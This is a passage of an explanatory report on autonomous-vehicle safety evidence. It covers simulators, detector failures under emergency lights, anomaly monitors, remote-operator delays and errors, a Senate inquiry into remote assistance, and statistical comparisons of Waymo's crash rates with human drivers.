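The lidar data needs the most checking, because Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, which shows what a flood looks like but not how a laser beam bounces off it. Waymo says it trained the model further to turn that knowledge into lidar data. Waymo has plenty of real lidar recordings of rain to compare with the results, but presumably none of a tornado. The Waymo car in San Antonio entered a flooded road two months after the announcement. The incident shows that being able to simulate a flood doesn't ensure that a car can handle one, but it doesn't prove that the simulator was wrong, since Waymo may not have tested that situation.

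Baidu connects its simulator to the driving software its robotaxis use. In simulation, the software has braked for a dog and for a fallen cone that came into view when the car ahead swerved, and it has driven complete trips around Hong Kong's airport. These demonstrations don't measure safety. *Apollo World* says that a reliable way to tell the driving software's errors from unrealistic behaviour by simulated road users "remains to be developed".

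World models can also predict safe outcomes too often. Recordings of dangerous moments nearly always end safely, because the driver who made the recording avoided the crash. A model trained on them may learn to predict that danger always passes. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison call this survivorship bias and test for it in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026). They stopped 100 real dashcam videos of crashes half a second before impact and had three models generate what happened next.

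| Model | Generated a crash when one was about to happen | Generated a crash in similar but safe videos |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% |
| New model, also trained on crash videos | 86% | 8% |

Vista and GEM avoided the crashes in odd ways. In one video, a van crossing the road vanished. In others, the car slowed down even though the researchers had told the model it would keep going.

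The researchers then tried the new model on real camera images from a van in Wisconsin. In six trials, they rolled a pedestrian dummy across the van's path, and each model had to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model chose to brake every time, while Vista did so 30% of the time. Before the dummy started to cross, the new model chose to brake unnecessarily in 10% of cases and Vista never did.

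The difference is large enough to be convincing for these models, despite the small number of trials. Vista and GEM are research models, so the results don't show that Waymo's or Baidu's simulator has the same bias. Both companies could run a similar test on their simulators and publish the results.

There is some evidence that generated scenes help software recognise rare objects. *M4World* (2026) adapted a world model with a few clips of a truck hauling trees, then used it to generate more. Training on the generated clips made a detector much better at finding such trucks, and about as good as before at everything else. However, the rare object was known in advance. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that generated hazardous scenes can be physically implausible, so doing better on them may not make a car safer on the road.

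### Flashing lights in front of a camera

Some crisis-like inputs are easy to create in a car park. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) studied the flashing lights of emergency vehicles after 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit parked police cars, ambulances or fire engines. The team, which included researchers from Ben-Gurion University and Fujitsu, filmed parked cars with seven driver-assistance cameras, including a Tesla's, and ran the videos through four open-source object detectors.

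A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and driving software ignores objects that score below some threshold. In the main test, the Tesla's front camera filmed a white Honda for 15 seconds with emergency lights off and 15 seconds with them on. The detectors' scores stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, falling below 0.4 for three of the detectors. In one pair of frames, the same detector scored the car 0.98 without the lights and 0.03 with them.

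Further tests support the explanation that the lights caused this. A light sensor measured about 1.3 flashes per second, and the detectors' scores rose and fell at the same rate. The team tried 14 flash patterns and found that the colour of the lights affected the scores. With red and blue lights, one detector scored the car below 0.4 in 20% of frames, but with blue lights alone it scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames. The problem was worse in the dark, where the same detector's lowest score was 0.59, compared with 0.95 in bright daylight. Software that follows objects from one frame to the next didn't fill in the missing detections.

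At 65 mph, a car covers about 22 metres during one cycle of those lights, so losing sight of a fire engine for part of each cycle could delay braking considerably. The size of the delay in a real car is unknown, because Feldman and colleagues had no access to the detectors that carmakers use. They also tested only cameras. Lidar supplies its own light, so a driverless taxi that has it should have a better chance of detecting the fire engine. Driver distraction also played a large part in the Tesla crashes. The study therefore shows a plausible cause of such crashes but can't establish what happened in any of the 16.

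The team also built a partial remedy, which filters out the glare and retrains the detector on images with added flashes. On YouTube videos, the share of scores above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100% for one detector, but only from 47% to 56% for another.

This experiment is strong because it changes one thing at a time, and engineers could use the same design for other emergencies. For smoke, they would need to measure the density in each run, because smoke drifts. For standing water, they would need to know the depth, since a shallow puddle and a flooded dip can look the same from above. For a dark traffic signal or an officer's hand gesture, the test has to record what the car does as well as what it detects, because the car may detect the officer perfectly and still not interpret the gesture correctly. People can also try to deceive a car's sensors, so engineers need separate security tests.

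### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

No test programme can include everything, so engineers also want cars to detect when they meet something new. An anomaly detector is a runtime monitor that compares incoming data with the training data. In one common design, a neural network learns to compress and rebuild ordinary road images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests distribution shift.

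Somebody has to decide how large an error should raise the alarm. A lower threshold catches more of the strange scenes but also raises more false alarms. A detector that checks once a second and is wrong 1% of the time raises 36 false alarms an hour. If the car stopped for each one, it would be useless and would endanger the traffic behind it.

Passing the alarms to people would not help at that rate. With the 3,000 cars and 70 remote agents that Waymo reported in February 2026, each agent would get a false alarm every 2.3 seconds if all the cars were driving. Reducing this to one false alarm per car every ten hours would require an error rate of one in 36,000.

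The car could wait for three alarms in a row before reacting, but false alarms aren't independent. An odd billboard that confuses the detector now will probably still be in view a second later. Three false alarms in a row would therefore happen more often than about once every 280 hours, which is the rate if they were independent. Waiting also delays the reaction by two seconds, in which a car at 34 mph travels 30 metres.

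An anomaly detector can flag unfamiliar scenes that pose little danger and miss dangerous ones that look familiar. A cyclist doing a wheelie may trigger an alarm, although the car only has to give him room. A flooded road may look enough like an ordinary wet one to trigger nothing. An alarm is therefore best treated as one reason for caution among several, with a mild first response such as slowing down.

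### From an anomaly monitor to a remote operator

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to connect such alarms to a series of fallbacks. The design, from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, has two monitors in the car. A function monitor checks whether several perception programs disagree about objects near the car's path. The area it checks grows with the car's speed and braking distance, and disagreements about objects beyond that area don't raise an alarm. An anomaly monitor looks for scenes unlike the training data.

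If one perception program disagrees with the majority, the car stops using that program's output. If the whole scene is unfamiliar, the car switches to a simpler program that doesn't use machine learning. This program groups lidar points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. Like the backup in a Simplex design, it does less but is easier to verify. The car can then continue with restrictions or make a safe stop.

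When the car can't resolve a problem, an operator in a remote command centre receives its live camera and lidar data. The operator can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send somebody to it. The car gets control back only when the operator confirms that the problem is over. Meanwhile, the car records the scene so that engineers can use the recording for training.

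The researchers tried both monitors in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3. In the first trial, they put a poster of a car on a box in the road. The camera program classified it as a truck, the lidar program didn't recognise a vehicle, and the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. With only two programs there was no majority, so the monitor could detect that one was wrong but couldn't identify which.

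In the second trial, a person lay in the road. The training data had no people in that position, so the anomaly monitor raised an alarm and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception program on the recording, it recognised the person and the alarm no longer went off. The design worked as intended, but the retest used much the same scene as the retraining, so it doesn't show that the program would recognise someone else lying on a different road at night.

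These trials show that the monitors can work, but not how well. Aslam and colleagues report no false alarm rate and have not yet tested the switch to the simpler program. A person lying down might not fit the program's cylinder, so the fallback could be weakest in the case that triggered it. The last step, calling a remote operator, is vulnerable to common-cause failure, because a wildfire could make the scene unfamiliar to every car in a district within minutes.

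## Remote operators: experiments and a Senate inquiry

A remote operator helping a stuck driverless car sees the scene only through the car's sensors, and has to understand it before sending back an answer or, in remote driving, a steering command. Slow understanding and wrong answers may be bigger problems than network delay, which gets much of the attention.

### Driving with a delayed picture

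With a total delay of a quarter of a second, a remote driver at 50 km/h brakes about 3.5 metres later than an equally alert driver in the seat.

*Effects of simulated time delay on teleoperators' performance in inter-urban conditions* (2023) describes a simulator experiment with 72 people and delays of 50, 150 and 250 milliseconds. Participants followed a car round a bend, had to react when it braked suddenly, and then drove on a highway. At 250 milliseconds they swerved more than at 50 and kept a less steady speed and distance on the bend. They also crashed 20% more often, though that difference could be due to chance. At 150 milliseconds their driving was not significantly worse than at 50.

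Operators may not realise that a delay is affecting them. In *Operating in the Unknown*, Jernberg and Andersson (2025) report on 114 people who drove simulated town and country roads with hazards such as a child running out from behind a bus. The longest delay was 289 milliseconds. The researchers hadn't told 88 of the people about the delay, and only three of those mentioned one. Others blamed tiredness, stiff brakes or oversensitive steering. In two of the three experiments, people felt less in control at the longest delay, but they drove about as well as before.

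In a fourth experiment, 18 people in a laboratory drove a real car on a test track 36 kilometres away. Most noticed a change when the delay reached 495 milliseconds, and they reported more effort and worse performance. Some thought the wind had picked up at the track. An operator who mistakes the delay for wind has no reason to report a bad connection, so the workstation should display the current delay.

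Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, tested longer delays on 25 people in a simulator. The route included situations where an automated driving system might be unable to continue, such as road works, a broken traffic signal and a faulty railway crossing. The researchers added up to 300 milliseconds to the equipment's built-in delay of about 413 milliseconds, and also varied the video quality. The crash rate with 300 milliseconds added was 2.29 times the rate with 100 added, but the 95% confidence interval (0.69 to 7.55) includes everything from a rate 31% lower to one more than seven times as high.

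The absolute number of crashes is more worrying, because it is high even for a track packed with hazards. With poor video and the shorter added delay, people crashed about 0.28 times per drive, or roughly seven crashes among 25 people, at an average speed of only about 23 km/h.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues suggest using heart rate to detect when an operator is overloaded, because they say it rose with both delay and poor video. Their results table contradicts the claim about video. At the shorter added delay, it shows heart rate 14 beats a minute higher when the video was better. The table also lists a heart rate of 66 beats a minute alongside a gap of 0.65 seconds between beats, which would mean 92 beats a minute. These figures need correcting before anyone uses them to design a monitoring system.

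Together, the experiments suggest that a delay of 150 milliseconds makes little difference to remote driving, 250 to 300 makes control somewhat worse, and 500 is a strain even on an empty test track. None of them recorded enough crashes to measure the added risk. A safe limit must also depend on speed, because in half a second a vehicle travels 1.4 metres at 10 km/h and 14 metres at 100 km/h.

### Several seconds to understand a scene

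*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) divides the operator's task into perceiving the road and the people on it, combining these details into one picture, and predicting what will happen next. Each stage is harder at a distance. The study cites 2001 research in which people watching a scene by video were poor at working out where they were and identifying objects.

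Compression can make this worse. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that degraded the video in steps and measured reaction times. Heavy compression significantly slowed people's reactions. Milder compression did not measurably change their reactions, but people already complained about the picture.

Distraction delays remote drivers far more than the network does. Newcastle University (2024) studied remote drivers who had to respond when an automated car needed them. Those who had been absorbed in reading reacted 5.3 seconds later on average, and their decisions took 4.2 seconds longer. At 50 km/h, a car covers 74 metres in 5.3 seconds, about 21 times as far as in a quarter-second network delay. Reading is a strong distraction, but an operator who has had nothing to do for an hour may well be thinking about something else.

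A car that has stopped somewhere harmless can wait those few seconds. The wait gets longer when several vehicles need the same operator. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested this with simulated cars approaching road works at about 120 km/h. Between one and four cars requested help at once, and the operator had to guide each one through 600 metres. Each car already had a path for the first 200 metres, which it would cover in six seconds if it kept its speed. As the number of cars rose, requests went unattended for longer. Overtaking was illegal in the road works, so a car left waiting would eventually cause a traffic jam in its lane.

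Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If each request takes 15 seconds and two arrive together, one car waits 15 seconds. If four arrive together, three cars wait 15, 30 and 45 seconds, or 90 in total. Doubling the number of cars from two to four makes the total wait six times as long, even if the operator never gets tired or confused. Whether operators also make more mistakes when they hurry from one scene to another is a separate question, and a more important one for safety.

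### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote assistance can fail even when the connection is good and the car is standing still. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes a clear case in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. Three human drivers then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another driver had passed the bus, an agent answered "No". The Waymo drove past with the stop arms still extended and the car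 behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

The agent who made the mistake worked in Novi, Michigan, not overseas. Network delay is an unlikely explanation because the bus was stationary and still displaying its signals when the car moved. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing, and the board has not yet explained why the agent gave that answer.

The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and a "No" could refer to either. It also omits the most important question, whether the car can legally and safely drive on. A busy agent could answer the question on the screen without considering what the car would do next.

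Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, so why didn't it? One likely reason is that the car asked because it was unsure, and had little basis for overruling the answer. Suppose its software put the chance of active signals at 70%, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance of active signals falls to:

(0.7 × 0.02) ÷ (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 4.5%

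A program that acts on the more likely possibility would therefore drive on. But passing a bus that is loading could kill a child, while waiting behind one that isn't wastes a minute, so a 4.5% chance of children crossing is far too high to justify moving. A better rule would let one agent keep the car stopped but require stronger evidence to let it move, such as the software no longer detecting any flashing lights or a second agent's answer, though two agents looking at the same poor picture might still make the same mistake.

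### Moving again after a safe stop

The Austin car had stopped only to wait for a bus. Restarting is harder when a vehicle has made a safe stop because something is wrong with it or its surroundings. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, including a failed sensor, a lost radio connection, flash ice, a passenger interfering, and combinations of events that no designer imagined. European rules require confirmation that the cause has gone before the vehicle leaves, but contain little guidance on how to check.

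In Kröger and Brettin's analysis, the operator has to:

- find out why the vehicle stopped, and whether that cause has really gone;
- check the condition of the vehicle, the people inside and the traffic around it;
- decide whether it should stay, rejoin the traffic or "limp" to a better place with reduced abilities;
- approve a manoeuvre or suggest another, which the driving software then checks;
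- watch how the vehicle performs once it is moving.

Leaving a stopped car where it is can be more dangerous than moving it. Suppose a car with a fault has stopped in a motorway lane. Fast traffic could hit it there, so the operator wants to move it to the shoulder. But on the way, the connection could drop, or the fault could make the car swerve into an even faster lane. Other drivers, who have started to treat the car as a stationary obstacle, may also not expect it to move. Kröger and Brettin point out that the operator may have only unacceptable options left. In that case, they suggest changing the operating limits so that the vehicle doesn't drive where a safe stop would leave it in an unacceptable position. The narrow street in the Simplex example led to the same remedy.

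The operator relies mainly on the stopped vehicle for information. This is reasonable if the car stopped for heavy rain, since its cameras still work and can show that the rain has ended. It is much less reasonable if the car stopped because a camera or the perception software failed, since the operator then sees the street through the faulty equipment, and a self-check that reports no fault may come from the software that caused the problem. This is a common-cause failure, which affects both the system and its human backup. For example, dirt on a sensor that hides a cyclist from the software may also hide the cyclist from the operator.

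An independent check would need another source, such as a second vehicle, a roadside camera, a technician on the spot or, if the robotaxi isn't empty, a passenger. Kröger and Brettin say operators must turn to additional sources when the vehicle can't supply reliable data, and they expect people will still have to go to some vehicles in person.

Their analysis carefully lists what can go wrong but does not measure how often it does. They worked through five of the reasons for stopping in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people. They considered only private cars, and they note that a fleet brings further problems, such as several vehicles needing the same piece of shoulder.

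### What the Senate inquiry asked

Experiments with volunteers can't show how commercial operators perform. In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies to try to find out (Markey, 2026). He asked where their remote staff worked, what licences and checks they needed, and how long the average and worst delays were. He also asked how often vehicles requested help, how often the answer changed a vehicle's plan, and whether remote assistance had contributed to any crash or near miss. He requested the companies' internal rules, including the number of vehicles per operator.

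The table combines the replies with *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Can they move a vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | No |
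| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | At 2 mph, to get a stopped car onto the shoulder |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

Waymo said in February that it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla therefore has the most need to publish the delay in its remote connection, because its staff may drive the car. Tesla told Markey that a remote driver can take over only at 2 mph or less, and that its system checks the connection first. These limits help a lot. At 10 mph, a car travels about 2.2 metres during half a second of delay.

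Markey's office cites a 2019 experiment to warn that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. According to Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, people in that experiment drove clearly worse with that delay in difficult tasks, such as steering around traffic cones, but often coped in simple or slow ones. The warning doesn't directly apply to remote assistance, and the office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for it.

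The inquiry also found that about half of Waymo's remote agents are in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules and gives the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. A US licence is a reasonable minimum requirement, but the Austin case suggests that agents based in the United States can still give wrong answers.

All seven companies declined to say how often their vehicles get remote help. Several called this information a trade secret, and May Mobility argued that companies' figures would not be comparable. Waymo and May Mobility also treated their answers about crashes and internal rules as confidential, and Tesla left those questions out of its reply. Motional said that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss.

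Some of what the companies disclosed is less informative than it looks. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% now. These percentages don't show how the total number of interactions changed. If the number of other interactions stayed the same, the total fell by almost 90%. If the total stayed the same, other interactions became more than nine times as common.

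Waymo's figures give a rough upper limit on how often its agents answer questions from its cars. About 70 agents on duty around the clock make 11,760 agent-hours a week, and the cars drove about four million miles in that time. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents never rested, they could answer about one question for every three miles driven. The true rate is presumably much lower, but the figures don't show how much lower.

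### The case for remote assistance as a backup

The companies argue that remote help adds a layer of safety to vehicles that are already safe without it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likens Aurora's remote staff to the dispatchers who support human truck drivers. A truck that gets no answer should still be able to reach safety, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo says in its reply that its cars request more context even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. When an agent does answer, the average wait is a matter of seconds. If one of Waymo's four centres fails, another takes over.

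Remote operation also has practical benefits. Tesla says direct control lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for an emergency worker or its own field staff. Motional can use people's answers as training data, so its vehicles need less help in future. Markey (2026) acknowledged, in a letter asking NHTSA to investigate the industry, that remote operators "may, in fact, be an important redundancy mechanism".

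This is a good argument for help that makes a vehicle more cautious, or that the vehicle can check for itself. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggests a path and the car waits because it has detected a cyclist about to cross that path. Remote assistance works as a backup there, because the car can rely on its own sensors to find the cyclist and doesn't need to trust the agent. In Austin, the car had already done the right thing and the answer undid it, so remote assistance introduced a new way to fail.

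The quality of the backup also depends on the people providing it. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work for less than eight hours and get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and speed, and withdraws their certification after a mistake until they have retrained. In 2025 it had TÜV SÜD audit the programme against the industry's own guidance. These precautions are sensible, but the replies don't include error rates, so outsiders can't compare the results of long and short shifts.

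Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. That requires at least three numbers: how often vehicles get an answer, how often the answer is wrong, and how often the vehicle acts on a wrong answer. If a fleet gets one answer per 100 miles, 1% of answers are wrong and the vehicles act on half of those, the fleet acts on one wrong answer every 20,000 miles. At four million miles a week, that would happen 200 times a week, probably harmlessly in most cases. The real figure could be far lower or higher, and the seven replies contain none of the three numbers.

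## Crash statistics: what the miles driven show

A driverless car's crash rate reflects the combined performance of its sensors, software, brakes and remote helpers. Calculating the rate requires the number of crashes and the number of miles driven. US companies must report crashes involving an automated driving system to NHTSA, but no national rule requires them to report mileage, and most publish little or none. Waymo publishes its mileage, so most of the evidence concerns Waymo.

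### How many miles it takes to show a low death rate

Suppose a fleet causes r deaths per mile on average, and the deaths are independent. The chance of no deaths in n miles is then e^(−rn). If this chance is below 5%, a record of no deaths would be so unlikely that we can reject that value of r. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3. After n miles without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is therefore about 3/n deaths per mile, at 95% confidence.

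Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3/n falls to that rate when n is 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

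Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below some limit. The relative uncertainty in a count of D random events is about 1.96/√D, so measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. If Waymo reaches its planned 20,000 cars and each drives as far as its cars did in February 2026, the fleet will need about six years to cover that distance.

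By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and was adding about four million a week. It doesn't report deaths separately because it says the mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result. It includes them in "serious injury or worse", which covers only three crashes, so at most three crashes in its comparison were fatal.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, provides a rough human comparison. In Waymo's cities, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's number is zero, that is strong evidence of a lower rate, because average human drivers would have no fatal crashes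 over that distance only about once in 400 times. If it is three, the evidence is weak, because average drivers would have three or fewer 15% of the time.

### Waymo's own comparison

Less severe crashes are more common, so their rates can be compared after fewer miles. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The crash counts in the table are taken or calculated from Waymo's figures to June 2026. The intervals come from the usual formula for random counts, with the human rate treated as exact.

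| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

These reductions are large, and chance can't explain them. The count of three could be slightly low, since Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and sometimes can't get a report in time. Injuries in intersection collisions fell by 96%, but those in rear-end collisions fell by only 48%, perhaps because a careful driver can do little about a car coming up from behind.

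The methods come from Waymo's own peer-reviewed work, most recently *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the paper found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. At the human crash rate Waymo now uses, that is about two crashes instead of twelve. With so few crashes, the true reduction could have been anywhere from about 40% to 98%, and the miles driven since then have made the result much more certain.

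### Insurance claims

Liability claims indicate responsibility better than crash counts do, because an insurer usually pays only if its customer contributed to the harm. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those against human drivers in the same areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, reductions of 88% and 92% relative to human drivers. Because the counts are so small, the intervals for these reductions are wide, at roughly 77–95% for property damage and 71–99% for injuries.

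Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human drivers in recent car models, which have better safety equipment. The reductions hardly changed, at 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Careful driving by people may explain more. When trained staff drove Waymo's cars manually for 14.4 million miles, injury claims were 45% below Swiss Re's baseline, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

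Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently. Repair costs matter because a minor bump can destroy an expensive sensor.

### An independent count of Waymo's crashes

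The IIHS study is the most important check on Waymo's figures, because it was done by researchers outside Waymo and used a different method. It first had to account for a difference in how crashes are reported. Until June 2025, companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact, including scrapes that a human driver would never report to the police. Waymo reported 372 driverless crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, or about 7.4 per million miles, while the police recorded 4.06 per million miles for human drivers in the same cities. Comparing these rates directly would make Waymo appear to crash nearly twice as often as people.

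Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and company branding. They counted doubtful cases as reportable. This left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

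| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result means little because it rests on two crashes. Some crash types have similarly small counts. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but that figure came from three crashes, and its uncertainty interval runs from 62% lower to more than three times as high. Waymo's newer figures are better evidence, with nine cyclist injuries where 65 were expected.

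Judging crashes from short descriptions is subjective, and the companies write the descriptions. The study's figures on police involvement offer a way to check the result. Across all companies, NHTSA's records mention the police in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged unreportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones. That is about 179 crashes, compared with the 159 that the researchers judged reportable or doubtful. If the same ratio holds for Waymo, counting crashes with police involvement instead would lower the reduction only from 68% to about 64%.

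### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo and IIHS agree that Waymo's cars crash less than people do, but they use very different benchmarks for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.27. Waymo's current rate there is 0.67, which is 90% below the first benchmark and 47% below the second.

Part of the gap comes from under-reporting. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo multiplies the human crash count by about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from location. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, but Waymo mostly drove in San Francisco itself during the study. Waymo uses local data and gives extra weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes. This seems fairer, but it makes the 90% figure depend heavily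 on a large statistical adjustment. The reduction is still substantial under the harsher IIHS benchmark.

Crashes are also easy to confuse with crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's figures count its own vehicles in crashes, so they should be compared with the second number. Using the first would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high relative to the national rate.

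The average human driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues note that a crash rate below this average doesn't by itself make a driverless car "safe". A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles they drive. The average is still useful to a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because it reflects the mix of drivers already on its roads.

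### Slow streets, mild weather and empty cars

Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drove mostly on slow streets, some of its advantage came from the streets. Nobody can say how much, because mileage by speed limit isn't available for either group. Waymo's adjustment for neighbourhood only partly corrects for this. Weather may also have contributed to the advantage, since Waymo's cities get little snow and only two of its 64 crashes happened on wet roads. Analysts have pointed out another limit, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

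The two comparisons leave out freeways. This is reasonable for judging city driving, but the 82% and 68% reductions don't measure safety on the freeways where Waymo's cars entered construction zones in 2026.

Empty cars make injuries look rarer because they have no occupants to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates this effect using crashes from several companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, but in 44% of those with passengers on board. The figure for human drivers was 66%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes.

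Waymo replies that its injury figures include pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. These points show that the overall reduction is real, but not that a passenger's own risk fell by exactly as much.

### When the software changes

A driverless fleet can get new driving software overnight, while a human driver changes slowly. Jang argues in a paper on insurance pricing that each release is in effect a new risk, so miles added up across many releases don't describe the current software. Waymo's miles also come from few places, with 89% driven in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

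Jang uses a standard insurance method to weight each city's crash record against the average for all the cities. The more crashes and miles a city has, the more its own record counts. In a model based on 116 million miles, the weights on cities' own records ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so even the best-documented city's estimate depended more on the shared average than on its own history. An insurer pricing robotaxis in a new city has no local history to use.

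Waymo defends combining miles from different versions of its technology by saying that safety researchers often do this, and that recent miles dominate its total because its fleet has grown so fast. About 37% of the miles date from the first half of 2026. At about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 83% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, almost the same as at 271 million. An earlier study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 now. The earlier rate came from about three crashes in 7.1 million miles, so the difference is no reason to think the cars have become worse.

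This steadiness is reassuring about releases on average, but a bad release could still go unnoticed for a while. Suppose new software made Waymo's cars as dangerous as average human drivers. In a week of four million miles, injury crashes would rise from about 3 to 15, which Waymo would surely notice. Serious crashes would average less than one, with a 43% chance of none. Minor injuries can therefore give early warning of a general decline in safety, but they would be much less useful for detecting a rare, deadly fault.

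### Other robotaxis and driverless trucks

Waymo's results don't carry over to other companies. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared early driverless operation in San Francisco and found a higher crash rate for Cruise, over about 750,000 miles, than for Waymo, over about a million. In the IIHS data, Cruise had 41 driverless crashes severe enough that people might have reported them to the police. Zoox had 10 crashes of that severity, none recorded as driverless. The IIHS data don't include mileage for either company, so neither count gives a crash rate.

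Tesla's cars had driven about 380,000 miles without a driver by late July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026). Average human drivers in the IIHS study would have had one or two police-reported crashes over that distance, so even a record of no crashes would not show that Tesla's cars are safer.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, from November 2026, compares types of crash, which avoids the need for the missing mileage. Jang used a language model to sort descriptions of 2,450 incidents, from all the companies that report to NHTSA, into the categories that the government uses for human crashes. The comparison uses only the driverless incidents among the 828 from 2021 to 2024, the years for which human data exist.

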